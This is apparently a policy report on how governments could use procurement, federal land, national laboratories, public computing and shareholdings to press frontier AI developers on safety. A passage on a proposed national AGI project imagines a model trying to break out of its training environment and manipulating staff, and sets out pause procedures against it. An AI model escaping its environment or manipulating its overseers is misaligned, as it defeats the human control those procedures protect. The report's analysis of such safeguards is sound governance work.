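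Government agencies have a reason to resist safeguards on the models they buy, because a refusal makes a model less useful to them. If a safeguard protects people outside the agency, such as those a surveillance system would watch, the agency gets little direct benefit from keeping it. NIH had a similar conflict of interest because it wanted the research it funded to succeed. But NIH had also written the biosafety rules, and its officials expected to answer for an accident. A procurement officer has no comparable responsibility for what a frontier model does outside the agency.

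Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disagreements with the Pentagon. Some of those disagreements might be about safety.

### Could a buyer-side condition reach AI developers?

The new federal rule on synthetic DNA requires grantees to buy only from suppliers that meet a screening standard. Government could apply the same idea to AI by requiring federal contractors and grantees to use only models whose developers meet a safety standard. This condition would cover far more spending than agencies' own purchases, because it would reach universities, hospitals, banks, defence firms and software companies.

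The month-long outside safety review discussed earlier would cost Anthropic an assumed $290 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 implies about $32.6 billion over a full year. Anthropic is assumed to keep 40% of each dollar after the cost of serving the customer. The customers' shares of revenue in the last two rows of the table are also assumptions.

| Sales that require the review | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Yearly profit at stake | Result |
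|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon contract alone | 0.3% | $40 million | Gives up the sales |
| AI that contractors and grantees use for federal work | 3% | $390 million | Accepts the review |
| All AI that contractors and grantees use | 20% | $2.6 billion | Accepts the review |

On these figures, the review is worth accepting if it protects more than about 2.2% of revenue. A three-month review would cost $830 million, and only the broadest version would get Anthropic to agree. The developer would also need a reason to do the review properly. If cheating put one year of the $2.6 billion at risk, honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of being caught were above 11%. Customers would easily notice if a developer skipped the review month, but would have trouble telling whether it had given the reviewers a weaker version of the model.

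The Anthropic dispute offers some evidence that pressure on customers can spread beyond the work it formally covers. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The exclusion covers only work for the Pentagon, but a contractor may find it simpler to drop a product than to prove which employees used it on which project. A safety condition could likewise lead contractors to drop a product from all their work.

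The main objection is that the government and its contractors need frontier models too. If a DNA supplier doesn't qualify, a laboratory can order from one that does, but only a few developers make the most capable AI. If none of them qualified, the government would have to waive the condition or make its own researchers and contractors use weaker tools. Trump gave agencies six months to replace a single developer's products. The threat to withhold government business would be more credible if at least one leading developer had already qualified, because agencies and contractors could switch to it and its rivals would lose sales.

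There is also no agreed test of whether a frontier model is safe. DNA screening software can be tested on sequences known to be dangerous, but a model that behaves well in a test may still behave badly in use. A purchasing condition could instead require conduct easier to verify, such as giving outside testers access, publishing their findings and reporting serious incidents. Like a condition on public power or sites, it would have to cover the whole company, or it would miss a more capable model the developer kept for its own research.

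GSA's March draft came closest to this mechanism among the recent federal rules. It covered both the AI that contractors supplied to the government and the AI they used to perform a federal contract, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. A software company using a chatbot to write code for an agency could therefore have needed a model whose developer accepted GSA's terms. But those terms included the broad licence and a ban on foreign AI, and the final clause generally exempts contractors' internal tools.

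The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, introduced in the Senate in 2023 and the House in 2024, would have required agencies to follow NIST's voluntary guidelines on managing AI risks and write them into contracts with AI suppliers. It did not become law. It would have applied to developers that sold AI to agencies, but not to those that sold only to federal contractors or grantees.

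A president might be able to impose a broader condition on contractors without a new statute. A 1949 law lets the president set policies for economical and efficient purchasing, and in 1979 the appeals court in Washington upheld President Carter's use of it to make large contractors follow wage and price guidelines. But several courts blocked President Biden's 2021 order requiring contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The government would have a better case for requiring safe AI in federal work than for controlling every model a contractor uses, because the AI used in federal work is more closely connected to what the government is buying.

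## Public computing, federal land and national laboratories as sources of leverage

Government can offer several things that money does not quickly buy. The table lists four of them.

| Resource | Who needs it most | What government could ask in return |
|---|---|---|
| Land with power lines nearby and fast permits | Developers and cloud companies short of data-centre capacity | Outside testing of models and protection against theft |
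| Time on public supercomputers | University researchers and start-ups | A risk review of each project |
| Classified knowledge about nuclear weapons | Developers that want to know whether a model could help someone build one | Access to models before release, and a duty to fix the dangers that testers find |
| Secure facilities and help against spies | Developers whose models foreign governments may try to steal | Inspections and tests of unreleased models |

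### The lease terms in Executive Order 14141

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which offered AI developers the use of federal land in exchange for safety duties. It told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three federal sites for frontier AI data centres, defined as centres able to train a model about as good as the best of its time. Developers would pay market rent and cover the costs of construction and power. They would get the land, faster permits and help connecting to the electricity grid, so that the centres could run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

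The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the two departments to put these duties into the leases, among others:

- follow government-selected security standards for the site and for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, allowing joint research and evaluations of models for national-security and other significant risks
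- take part in regular national-security assessments, and offer models to the government for security work on terms at least as good as market rates
- report who had invested in the site and its models, and limit the role of investors whom the departments considered a security risk
- plan to offer spare computing to start-ups and small firms

The departments had some discretion, because they had to require these terms only as far as their legal authority and the public interest allowed.

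The evaluation duty covered any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, or in the course of work there. If a developer trained one model on federal land in Idaho and another in its own data centre in Texas, the duty would cover the Idaho model. It would also cover the Texas model if the developer later served customers with it from the Idaho site, but not if the model never left Texas. The condition therefore reached further than a rule for a single funded project, but less far than the NIH Guidelines, which apply across a whole institution.

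The duty also did not require a model to meet any standard. The AI Safety Institute could have tested a model and found it dangerous, but the order gave it no power to stop the release.

Whether a developer would have accepted depends mainly on how much time the federal site saved. In the earlier example, opening a large data centre a year early was worth $4 billion in extra profit. If evaluations cost $20 million a year and delay nothing, they add $200 million over a ten-year lease, so the site is worth taking if it opens at least 18 days sooner than a private one. If the evaluations also delay one major release a year by a month, the assumed cost rises to $290 million a year, or $2.9 billion over the lease, and the site would have to open almost nine months sooner. On these figures, the government could fairly easily get developers to accept testing in exchange for federal land, but it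 could get them to accept delays only if private sites were much slower to open.

No developer appears to have faced that choice. President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, and the Energy Department issued its first solicitation under his administration that September. His replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), still offers federal land and calls for financial support for large data-centre projects, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. It does not require developers to let anyone evaluate their models, and it sets no security standard for model weights.

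### What the Energy Department asks for now

In April 2025 the Department of Energy named 16 sites that could host AI data centres. Its *AI Infrastructure on DOE Lands Request for Information* advertised the sites' existing energy infrastructure and the chance of faster permits. In July the department chose four sites with a nuclear history: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky.

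Idaho National Laboratory was the first site for which the Department of Energy sought proposals, in *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). The lawyers McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* that the department offered no funding and expected projects to fund themselves. Tenants would pay rent mainly in cash under an operating lease of ten years or more. They could offer the department computing time or other benefits, but did not have to.

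According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, the department planned to use shortcuts in environmental review liberally, but would not share its internal electricity network or water rights, or provide a fibre connection. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, another law firm's review of all four solicitations, found that the government was offering the land "as is, where is". Tenants must arrange their own grid connections, which the firm considered one of the largest risks to such projects. The department's offer in Idaho was therefore mostly land and quicker paperwork, which would not solve a developer's shortage of electricity.

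Two projects moved forward in July 2026. At Paducah, the Department of Energy chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus, part of a privately funded project costing more than $100 billion. According to *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the project will have more generation and storage than the campus needs, so it can send spare electricity to the regional grid. At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, picked the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre. That project would also have its own power plant, to avoid shifting costs to existing electricity customers.

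The department had announced a similar project at Portsmouth, Ohio, in March (ABC News, *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center*, 2026). At Oak Ridge, however, it was no longer accepting the proposals it had asked for, Pounds reported in August (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*).

The Paducah and Savannah River announcements include commitments on electricity but none on AI safety. The government can evidently win concessions from companies that want its land, and it has used that bargaining power to protect people's electricity bills.

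Adding safety terms would be harder than adding electricity terms because the tenant may not develop AI. Brookfield is an investor and Amentum is an engineering firm, and either could rent the computing to somebody else. A lease would have to make the tenant pass the safety duties on to every AI company that used the building, much as an NIH grantee passes grant terms on to its partners. The government would also have to add these terms before signing, while it could still choose another bidder.

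Construction at Paducah should finish in 2031, so a developer that needs more computing next year has little reason to accept a burdensome condition for a building there.

### The Genesis Mission's agreements with companies

The Energy Department also offers companies access to its scientists, data and machines through the Genesis Mission, the AI-for-science programme. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) put the programme at $5 billion. New Mexico's Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories lead 13 of its projects, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

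In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. OpenAI described its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and preparing later agreements. Such memoranda usually create no enforceable duties. The presidential order that launched the programme did call for strict rules on cybersecurity, data access and the vetting of outside users. Those rules protect the government's data from misuse by its partners but do not address risks to the public from the partners' models.

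The laboratories' experimental data could give the department more leverage than land, since a company cannot buy decades of unpublished results elsewhere. The department could, for example, require a developer that trains a model on the data to let federal experts test the model for weapons-related dangers before release. But the department wants the companies' models for its own research, so it would also lose if a partner withdrew.

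Supercomputer time gives the department less leverage. The NNSA (2026) plans two new machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia technology. Frontier developers can also buy Nvidia chips, and in far larger numbers.

### Testing Claude for nuclear dangers

Private companies cannot buy some kinds of knowledge. US law keeps nuclear weapon designs secret, so a developer needs the government's help, not just hired experts, to check whether its model reveals too much about them.

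Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in April 2024. It made a version of Claude available in a top-secret computing environment, where NNSA's specialists could question the model and check its answers against classified knowledge. NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The list left out anything that Anthropic's staff could not legally see.

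Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. To protect users' privacy, the partners tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts. It caught about 95% of the weapons-related ones and raised no false alarms. But when Anthropic tried it on real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations, especially when nuclear issues were in the news. Anthropic announced the results in August 2025 and offered to share the method with other developers.

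NNSA learned what a leading model could do in the agency's own field, and Anthropic got a better filter than it could have designed alone. The test results are encouraging but limited, because questions from someone trying to build a weapon would be more carefully disguised than the artificial test prompts.

The arrangement seems to have placed no binding duty on Anthropic. By Anthropic's public account, the company chose to test its model and use the classifier, and NNSA gained no power to delay a release. If NNSA had withdrawn, Anthropic would have lost expert advice but could still have sold Claude. The arrangement also depended on good relations between Anthropic and the government, which the Pentagon dispute damaged in 2026.

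NNSA's knowledge would give it much more leverage if developers had to pass a nuclear-risk test before releasing a model, because only the government could run a complete one. That requirement would have to come from outside NNSA, such as from a statute or a major customer.

Protection against spies has a similar weakness as leverage. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, judged that no AI company had reached the third level of RAND's five-level security scale, the level that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels, which are meant to stop leading foreign governments. A developer worried about theft might well accept inspections in return for that help. But the US government does not want China to steal an American model either, so a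 threat to withdraw the protection would not be very believable.

### Who may use public computers, and on what terms

The American NAIRR pilot, the United Kingdom's AI Research Resource and the European Union's AI factories all give selected users free or subsidized computing.

| | US NAIRR pilot | UK AI Research Resource | EU AI factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | Researchers and teachers at US institutions, and some small firms with federal grants | UK researchers, public bodies and smaller companies | European start-ups, small firms and researchers |
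| How users get time | Short research proposals | Calls for proposals of different sizes | Applications of different sizes, with quick decisions on small ones |
| Main conditions | Open research and a report on results | UK rules on research security | Establishment in a participating country, EU law and ethical principles |
| Place of AI safety | The topic of the first call for projects | Priority access for the government's AI safety institute | Part of a general commitment to trustworthy AI |

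None of these programmes has anything like the institution-wide reach of the NIH Guidelines. Their conditions mostly concern the project that uses the machine, so a start-up can train one model on a European supercomputer under EuroHPC's rules and another on a rented private one without them. (EuroHPC is the body that runs the EU's shared supercomputers. The EU's AI Act may apply to both models, but it does so whether or not the company takes public computing.)

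The American and British programmes promote safety mainly through the projects and users they choose. NAIRR's first call, in early 2024, was for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and 35 projects received computing time that May. This adds to safety research directly and requires no enforcement, but it does not affect developers that never apply.

Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the firms that donated computing, model access or other support to the NAIRR pilot. If the National Science Foundation excluded one of them, the researchers it supports would lose more than the company would.

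### When cheaper compute makes AI safer or more dangerous

Government could also subsidize the frontier developers' own computing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled what this would do to safety when developers are racing each other. Each developer buys compute and divides it between making its system perform better and making it safer, according to two formulas:

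performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A, B | How productive a developer is at safety and at performance |
| α, β | How quickly safety and performance improve with more compute |
| θ | How much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises |
| r | The price of a unit of compute |
| d | What each developer loses in a disaster |

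"Safety" is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. A value of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance of all competitors, and the winner's prize is worth 1. Each developer then tries to maximize

(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × d) − (r × compute bought).

If the developers are identical, lowering the price of compute makes a disaster more likely when θ > α/β and less likely when θ < α/β.

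Suppose, for example, that α and β are both 0.5, a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, and cheaper compute leads it to double its spending on both safety and capability. If θ is 0.5, the extra safety work outweighs the extra danger, and the chance rises to 91.5%. If θ is 1.5, the more capable system is so much harder to control that the chance falls to 88.3%, despite the doubled safety spending.

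Nobody knows the real value of θ. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. Their results are patterns they found by solving the model for many combinations of values, not mathematical proofs.

In the model, subsidizing only one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, but only if the subsidy is so large that rivals can no longer compete. The winner can then concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the prize is fixed, and it may not hold if the developer also wants to build advanced AI sooner for its own sake. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk even when it goes to a somewhat more careful company, because a competitor that falls behind may neglect safety to catch up. Public computing at its present scale could not make Google or OpenAI uncompetitive, so the model's most optimistic result is of little practical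 use here.

### What a safety condition adds to a subsidy

Jensen and colleagues left subsidies with safety conditions to future research, but their formulas can show what such a condition must achieve. Suppose a developer uses 10 units of compute for safety and 90 for performance, with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. Let α and β be 0.5 and θ be 1, so that extra compute on its own neither helps nor harms. The government then gives the developer 10 more units.

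| Condition on the 10 public units | Safety compute | Performance compute | Chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the developer keeps its usual split | 11 | 99 | 90.0% |
| The public units must go to safety, but the developer moves its own 10 units to performance | 10 | 100 | 89.5% |
| The developer must do 10 units more safety work in total | 20 | 90 | 92.7% |

Under the second condition, the subsidy makes a disaster slightly more likely, even though the condition looks strict and the developer fully complies with it. Developers can easily move compute between uses, so a condition has to govern a developer's total safety work.

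A condition on a developer's total safety work would be hard to enforce. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether customers are training a model or running one, but it is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. Some research does both. A government inspector could easily count a developer's chips without being able to tell how many were used for safety research.

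Gan also considers where extra safety compute should come from within a single company. In the paper's starting case, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. Taking the extra compute from customers leaves the development schedule unchanged. Taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety researchers more time but delays better models for customers.

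The paper assumes a regulator that can impose the split, so it does not show whether a company would accept one in return for a subsidy. It does suggest that safety work is more useful when done early, because the knowledge gained protects against all the later danger. In a scenario with an assumed 75% risk of catastrophe, safety work funded from customers' compute and concentrated early cuts the risk to 51%. The figures depend on that scenario, but the reasoning favours offering conditional compute before models become more dangerous.

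### Is public computing too small to matter?

The obvious objection to using public computing as a lever is that public systems provide far less computing than frontier AI companies use. The EU's AI factories have offered up to 50,000 chip-hours through their fast application route, enough to run about 70 chips for a month. Meta used roughly 31 million chip-hours, over 600 times as much, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public AI supercomputer, has 5,448 chips, while a single 2025 agreement with Google gave Anthropic access to as many as a million.

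Supporters of public computing can reply that even small allocations of computing time matter to small users. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, 50,000 hours are worth $150,000. University groups and many start-ups would spend $5,000 of staff time on a risk review to get them. A public computing programme could therefore copy Stanford's ethics review, or ask a start-up to test its model for dangerous uses before publishing the weights.

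The reply is correct about those users, but public computing still does not give leverage over frontier developers. A start-up successful enough to build a frontier model will also be able to rent its own chips, so a condition on public computing will stop binding it at about the time its models become most worrying.

Giving computing to safety researchers is useful even if it gives the government no leverage over AI developers. With enough chips, a university group can study openly available models, repeat companies' experiments and check their claims. But it cannot examine a closed model's weights without the developer's permission. The government could make that access a condition of leasing federal land, which would be more useful to outside researchers than the spare computing that Executive Order 14141 reserved for small firms.

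## Public frontier AI projects and state ownership

A government that cannot make AI developers depend on its grants or computers can try to build frontier AI itself, or to own part of the companies that build it. It has four main options. A public laboratory trains its own model with public money. An international project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pools several countries' money, chips and staff. A single national project brings a country's private developers under government control. A government shareholding gives the state part ownership of companies that otherwise stay private.

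| Form | Government's hold on safety | What the hold requires |
|---|---|---|
| Public laboratory | It can order tests or stop a release, and its practices can become a standard for private developers | A model good enough for a fair comparison, and a regulator, court or buyer that adopts the standard |
| CERN for AI | Member states set the rules for everyone who uses the shared chips and staff | Chips and scientists that developers cannot easily find elsewhere |
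| Single national project | It commands all frontier training in the country | Legal power over the companies, and someone inside the project who can refuse to go ahead |
| Government shareholding | It has votes, vetoes or access to information | Rights written into the deal, and a willingness to use them at the cost of its own profits |

### Switzerland's public model

A government can appoint a public laboratory's director, require tests and cancel a release without bargaining with anyone. Using the laboratory to influence private developers takes longer. The laboratory must first show that a safety practice works on a capable model and publish what it cost. A regulator, court or large customer must then treat the practice as something any careful developer would do. The NIH Guidelines influenced biotechnology companies in a similar way, through the threat of negligence suits.

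Switzerland has the best-documented example. In September 2025, two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model in two sizes. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. The training data excludes websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even if the request came after the pages had been copied, and the training method makes the model less likely to repeat text word for word. Apertus did well on multilingual tests against other fully open models but was far behind the best commercial ones.

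The developers estimated that the larger version would take about 90 days to train on 4,096 chips, which would cost about $27 million at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. The $5 billion that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's research and training in 2024 is almost 190 times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since OpenAI's figure covers a year of experiments and the Swiss one covers a single training run. But the gap between single runs is also large. The larger Apertus used about a third of the computing that Belfield gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier.

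Apertus therefore sets a useful standard for documenting training data and respecting website owners' wishes. A company that calls either impossible now has to explain why Swiss universities could do it. But Apertus cannot show how to contain a model capable of serious cyberattacks, because it lacks that capability. The Swiss government also gave up most of its control when the weights became public, since anyone can download them and train the safeguards away.

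### National programmes that pay others to build

Most of the national projects begun in 2025 and 2026 support companies or nonprofits instead of setting up state laboratories. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million for the nonprofit Ai2 to build open models for science. The same month, South Korea chose five teams to build national models, with a reported 530 billion won (about $390 million) in support and teams eliminated in regular rounds.

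The Korean competition required each team to build its model independently. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, after finding that its model used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. A safety condition could be enforced in the same way. But Naver did not try to win back a place. Like Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute, it had enough money to continue developing AI without the government's support.

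The European Union has several overlapping programmes. It is helping to fund OpenEuroLLM, a €37.4 million project in which 20 organisations are building open language models. In an earlier competition, it gave four start-ups two million hours each on European supercomputers, and one of them, Latvia's Tilde, used its share to train a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages. In October 2025 the European Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring Europe's leading developers together. These programmes may give Europe better models in its own languages, but none has so far produced a model that competes with the leading American ones.

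### A CERN for AI

CERN's member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, and each has one vote on CERN's governing council. A physicist who wants to use the Large Hadron Collider has to follow CERN's rules because there is no other machine like it.

An AI version would gain influence over safety in stages. Governments would first sign a treaty and commit money for several years. The project would then buy enough chips and hire good enough staff to train a frontier model, and its council would set safety rules for all work on the shared machines. Developers that disliked the rules could keep using their own data centres unless the project offered something they could not get elsewhere or its members restricted the supply of chips to outsiders.

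Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Access to advanced chips would be a main incentive to join. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, increase investment if the results justified it, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. In a related proposal, countries without certified AI regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield expects a joint project to be more legitimate and secure than one run by a large company or a single country, but acknowledges that the case is weaker if frontier training becomes much cheaper. These institutions might also take years or decades to build, which is a serious drawback when companies release new frontier models every few months.

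The Commission's existing plans resemble CERN more in name than in structure. In February 2025, the Commission described a €20 billion programme of "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, as "akin to a CERN for AI". At this year's pace, the four American companies discussed earlier invest €20 billion in about 12 days. A separate project to pool computing, data and talent for AI in science began in November 2025 with €107 million. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has estimated that a European project aimed at frontier AI would need €30–35 billion in its first three years.

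Even with that money, Europe would have trouble attracting researchers who can earn millions of dollars in company shares. It also relies mainly on American-designed chips, so it could not easily deny them to American developers. Its best leverage is the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, but withholding the machines would start a trade dispute with the project's most useful potential partner.

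### A single national project

A government could instead take charge of existing private developers in its country. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to reduce the dangers of a possible US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. She takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea.

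The government would first need authority over the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and make companies accept national defence contracts. If the project took all the available computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model, even if the government had not formally nationalized any company. She notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act would allow this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

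One advantage would be a single standard for when to pause. A private developer that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor without similar ones got ahead. A project with no domestic rivals would not face that pressure at home.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends seven safety features:

1. reporting rules that quickly bring dangerous capabilities to leaders' attention, with protection for staff who dissent
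2. procedures for emergency pauses
3. a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers
4. internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe
5. a division that tracks foreign progress and plans for crises
6. a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements
7. limits on how far AI systems may speed up or control AI research

Under the proposal, a junior engineer who saw a model trying to break out of its training environment could ask a designated colleague to halt the run immediately. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, so the model could not manipulate them. The engineer might have to justify the pause to the auditors and the risk team within an hour. If they found the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The board would make the final decision on whether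 to resume training, probably by a supermajority.

The board would also have to approve a model before training, after the main stage of training, before staff could use it, and whenever it gained new permissions. At each point, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor's core will melt, but AI researchers have no comparable method for highly advanced models. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore expects that strict use of safety cases would sometimes force the project to stop.

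The proposal therefore depends on the board's power to refuse. The board that monitors safety at US nuclear weapons sites is a partial model. The president appoints up to five experts, subject to Senate approval, and no more than three may belong to one party. But that board can only make recommendations, so Congress would have to give the AI board stronger powers. A president who had started the project to beat China might still pressure the AI board or persuade Congress to abolish it.

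Hastings-Woodhouse bases the features partly on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The paper does not give the number of experts, their names or the interview questions, and it does not separate their recommendations from the author's own conclusions. The features are better read as a reasoned design, supported by examples from aviation, car manufacturing and nuclear power, than as evidence of expert consensus.

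The US government has not begun such a project. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A group of senior officials can coordinate policy, but a national project would also need engineers, chips and legal control of the companies. Later that month Ackerman called for full public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that wealthy owners should not control.

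### The Intel stake and the limits of owning shares

Owning shares in an AI company gives a government influence over safety only through the rights attached to those shares. To use them to stop the release of a dangerous model, officials must first learn about the model, which requires a board seat or a right to information. They then need enough votes to change the board, or a specific veto, because ordinary shareholders cannot usually order managers to delay a product.

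In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants and other awards that Intel had been promised but had not yet received, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The government got no board seat and no special access to information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5% only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip-manufacturing business.

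The deal removed terms in Intel's original grant that tied payments to construction milestones and let the government reclaim money or share in profits in some circumstances. In the model used earlier, L fell because Intel had much less public money left to lose. The stake was a good investment, with the shares worth over $15 billion by the end of 2025, nearly twice the purchase price. But a grant with enforceable terms would have given the government more control over what Intel did.

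A much smaller holding can give a government more power. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received a single "golden share", which carries special vetoes. For example, the company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters or production abroad, or to close certain plants early. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the administration objected. With a similar share in an AI company, the government could block the release of a model that outside experts had not tested.

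### Proposals for stakes in AI companies

Politicians from both main parties took up the idea in 2026. On June 5 Trump told reporters he wanted to make the public partners in AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders published a much more ambitious bill two weeks later. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with over $200 million in annual sales, giving a public fund half of each company's AI business. The president would appoint the fund's seven-member board, subject to Senate approval.

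Sanders wants the fund to provide safety powers as well as money. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), he argued that public voting shares would let Americans prevent AI developments that would harm them. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a shareholder resolution but could not pass one if all other shareholders opposed it. It would therefore mainly influence who sits on the board, and could still struggle to stop a particular release in time.

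The bill would also give the government a financial interest in fast growth. Sanders estimates that the fund would hold nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, about $350 billion. The fund could not sell shares, so this money would have to come from dividends. If private owners received the same dividends on their half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, over eight times OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue. Other companies would also contribute, but a fund under pressure to make such payments would be reluctant to accept delays for safety. Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

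The *Financial Times* reported in July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company and had suggested that its rivals do the same. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report (*OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House at that point, according to PYMNTS (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). When *TIME* asked Trump in the autumn about taking stakes in both companies, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

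At OpenAI's autumn valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion. The stake would not let the government outvote the other shareholders, and owning shares in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favour it over Anthropic. A week before the offer became public, the administration, which owned no shares in OpenAI, had persuaded the company to delay the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model.

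| | Share of company | Power over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% | Votes with the board on most matters |
| U.S. Steel | One golden share | Vetoes over listed decisions |
| Sanders bill | 50% of the AI business | Half the votes |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% | Not settled |

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes for their "civic dividends", which they say critics overlook. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that ownership would give the government major control over AI companies and a reason never to let them fail. The Sanders bill partly addresses this objection by forbidding the fund from bailing out AI companies, though a later Congress could lift the ban.

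How the government uses the rights attached to a stake will depend on who is in office. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are already considering how to use the government's holdings for their own goals after the 2028 election. An administration could use a veto meant for dangerous models to save jobs in a swing state or punish a political opponent. A narrow list of permitted uses, as in the U.S. Steel agreement, would reduce this risk.

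### Race, power, accidents and cost

Critics worry that a national project would speed up the race with China. This is plausible, because the desire to win would probably be the reason for starting one. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed its lack of caution on exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress. She proposes separating the people who assess foreign progress from those who build the AI, so that the builders cannot exaggerate a threat to justify moving faster.

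Supporters can reply that a single project would end the existing race between American companies and give China one organisation to negotiate with. But officials would find it much harder to sustain a pause at home if they believed that China was close behind. The reply is more convincing for a project that includes several countries and can verify that rivals are slowing down.

A single project would also give a few people enormous power. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests planning for a coup attempt by people inside the project and limiting the board to technical safety, but leaves the wider problem to others. Private control of frontier AI is already concentrated, which is also a danger, but companies compete and a government can restrain them. A government that runs the only project has no outside regulator. The Harvard and Anthropic disputes give reason to doubt that officials would use such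 power only for safety.

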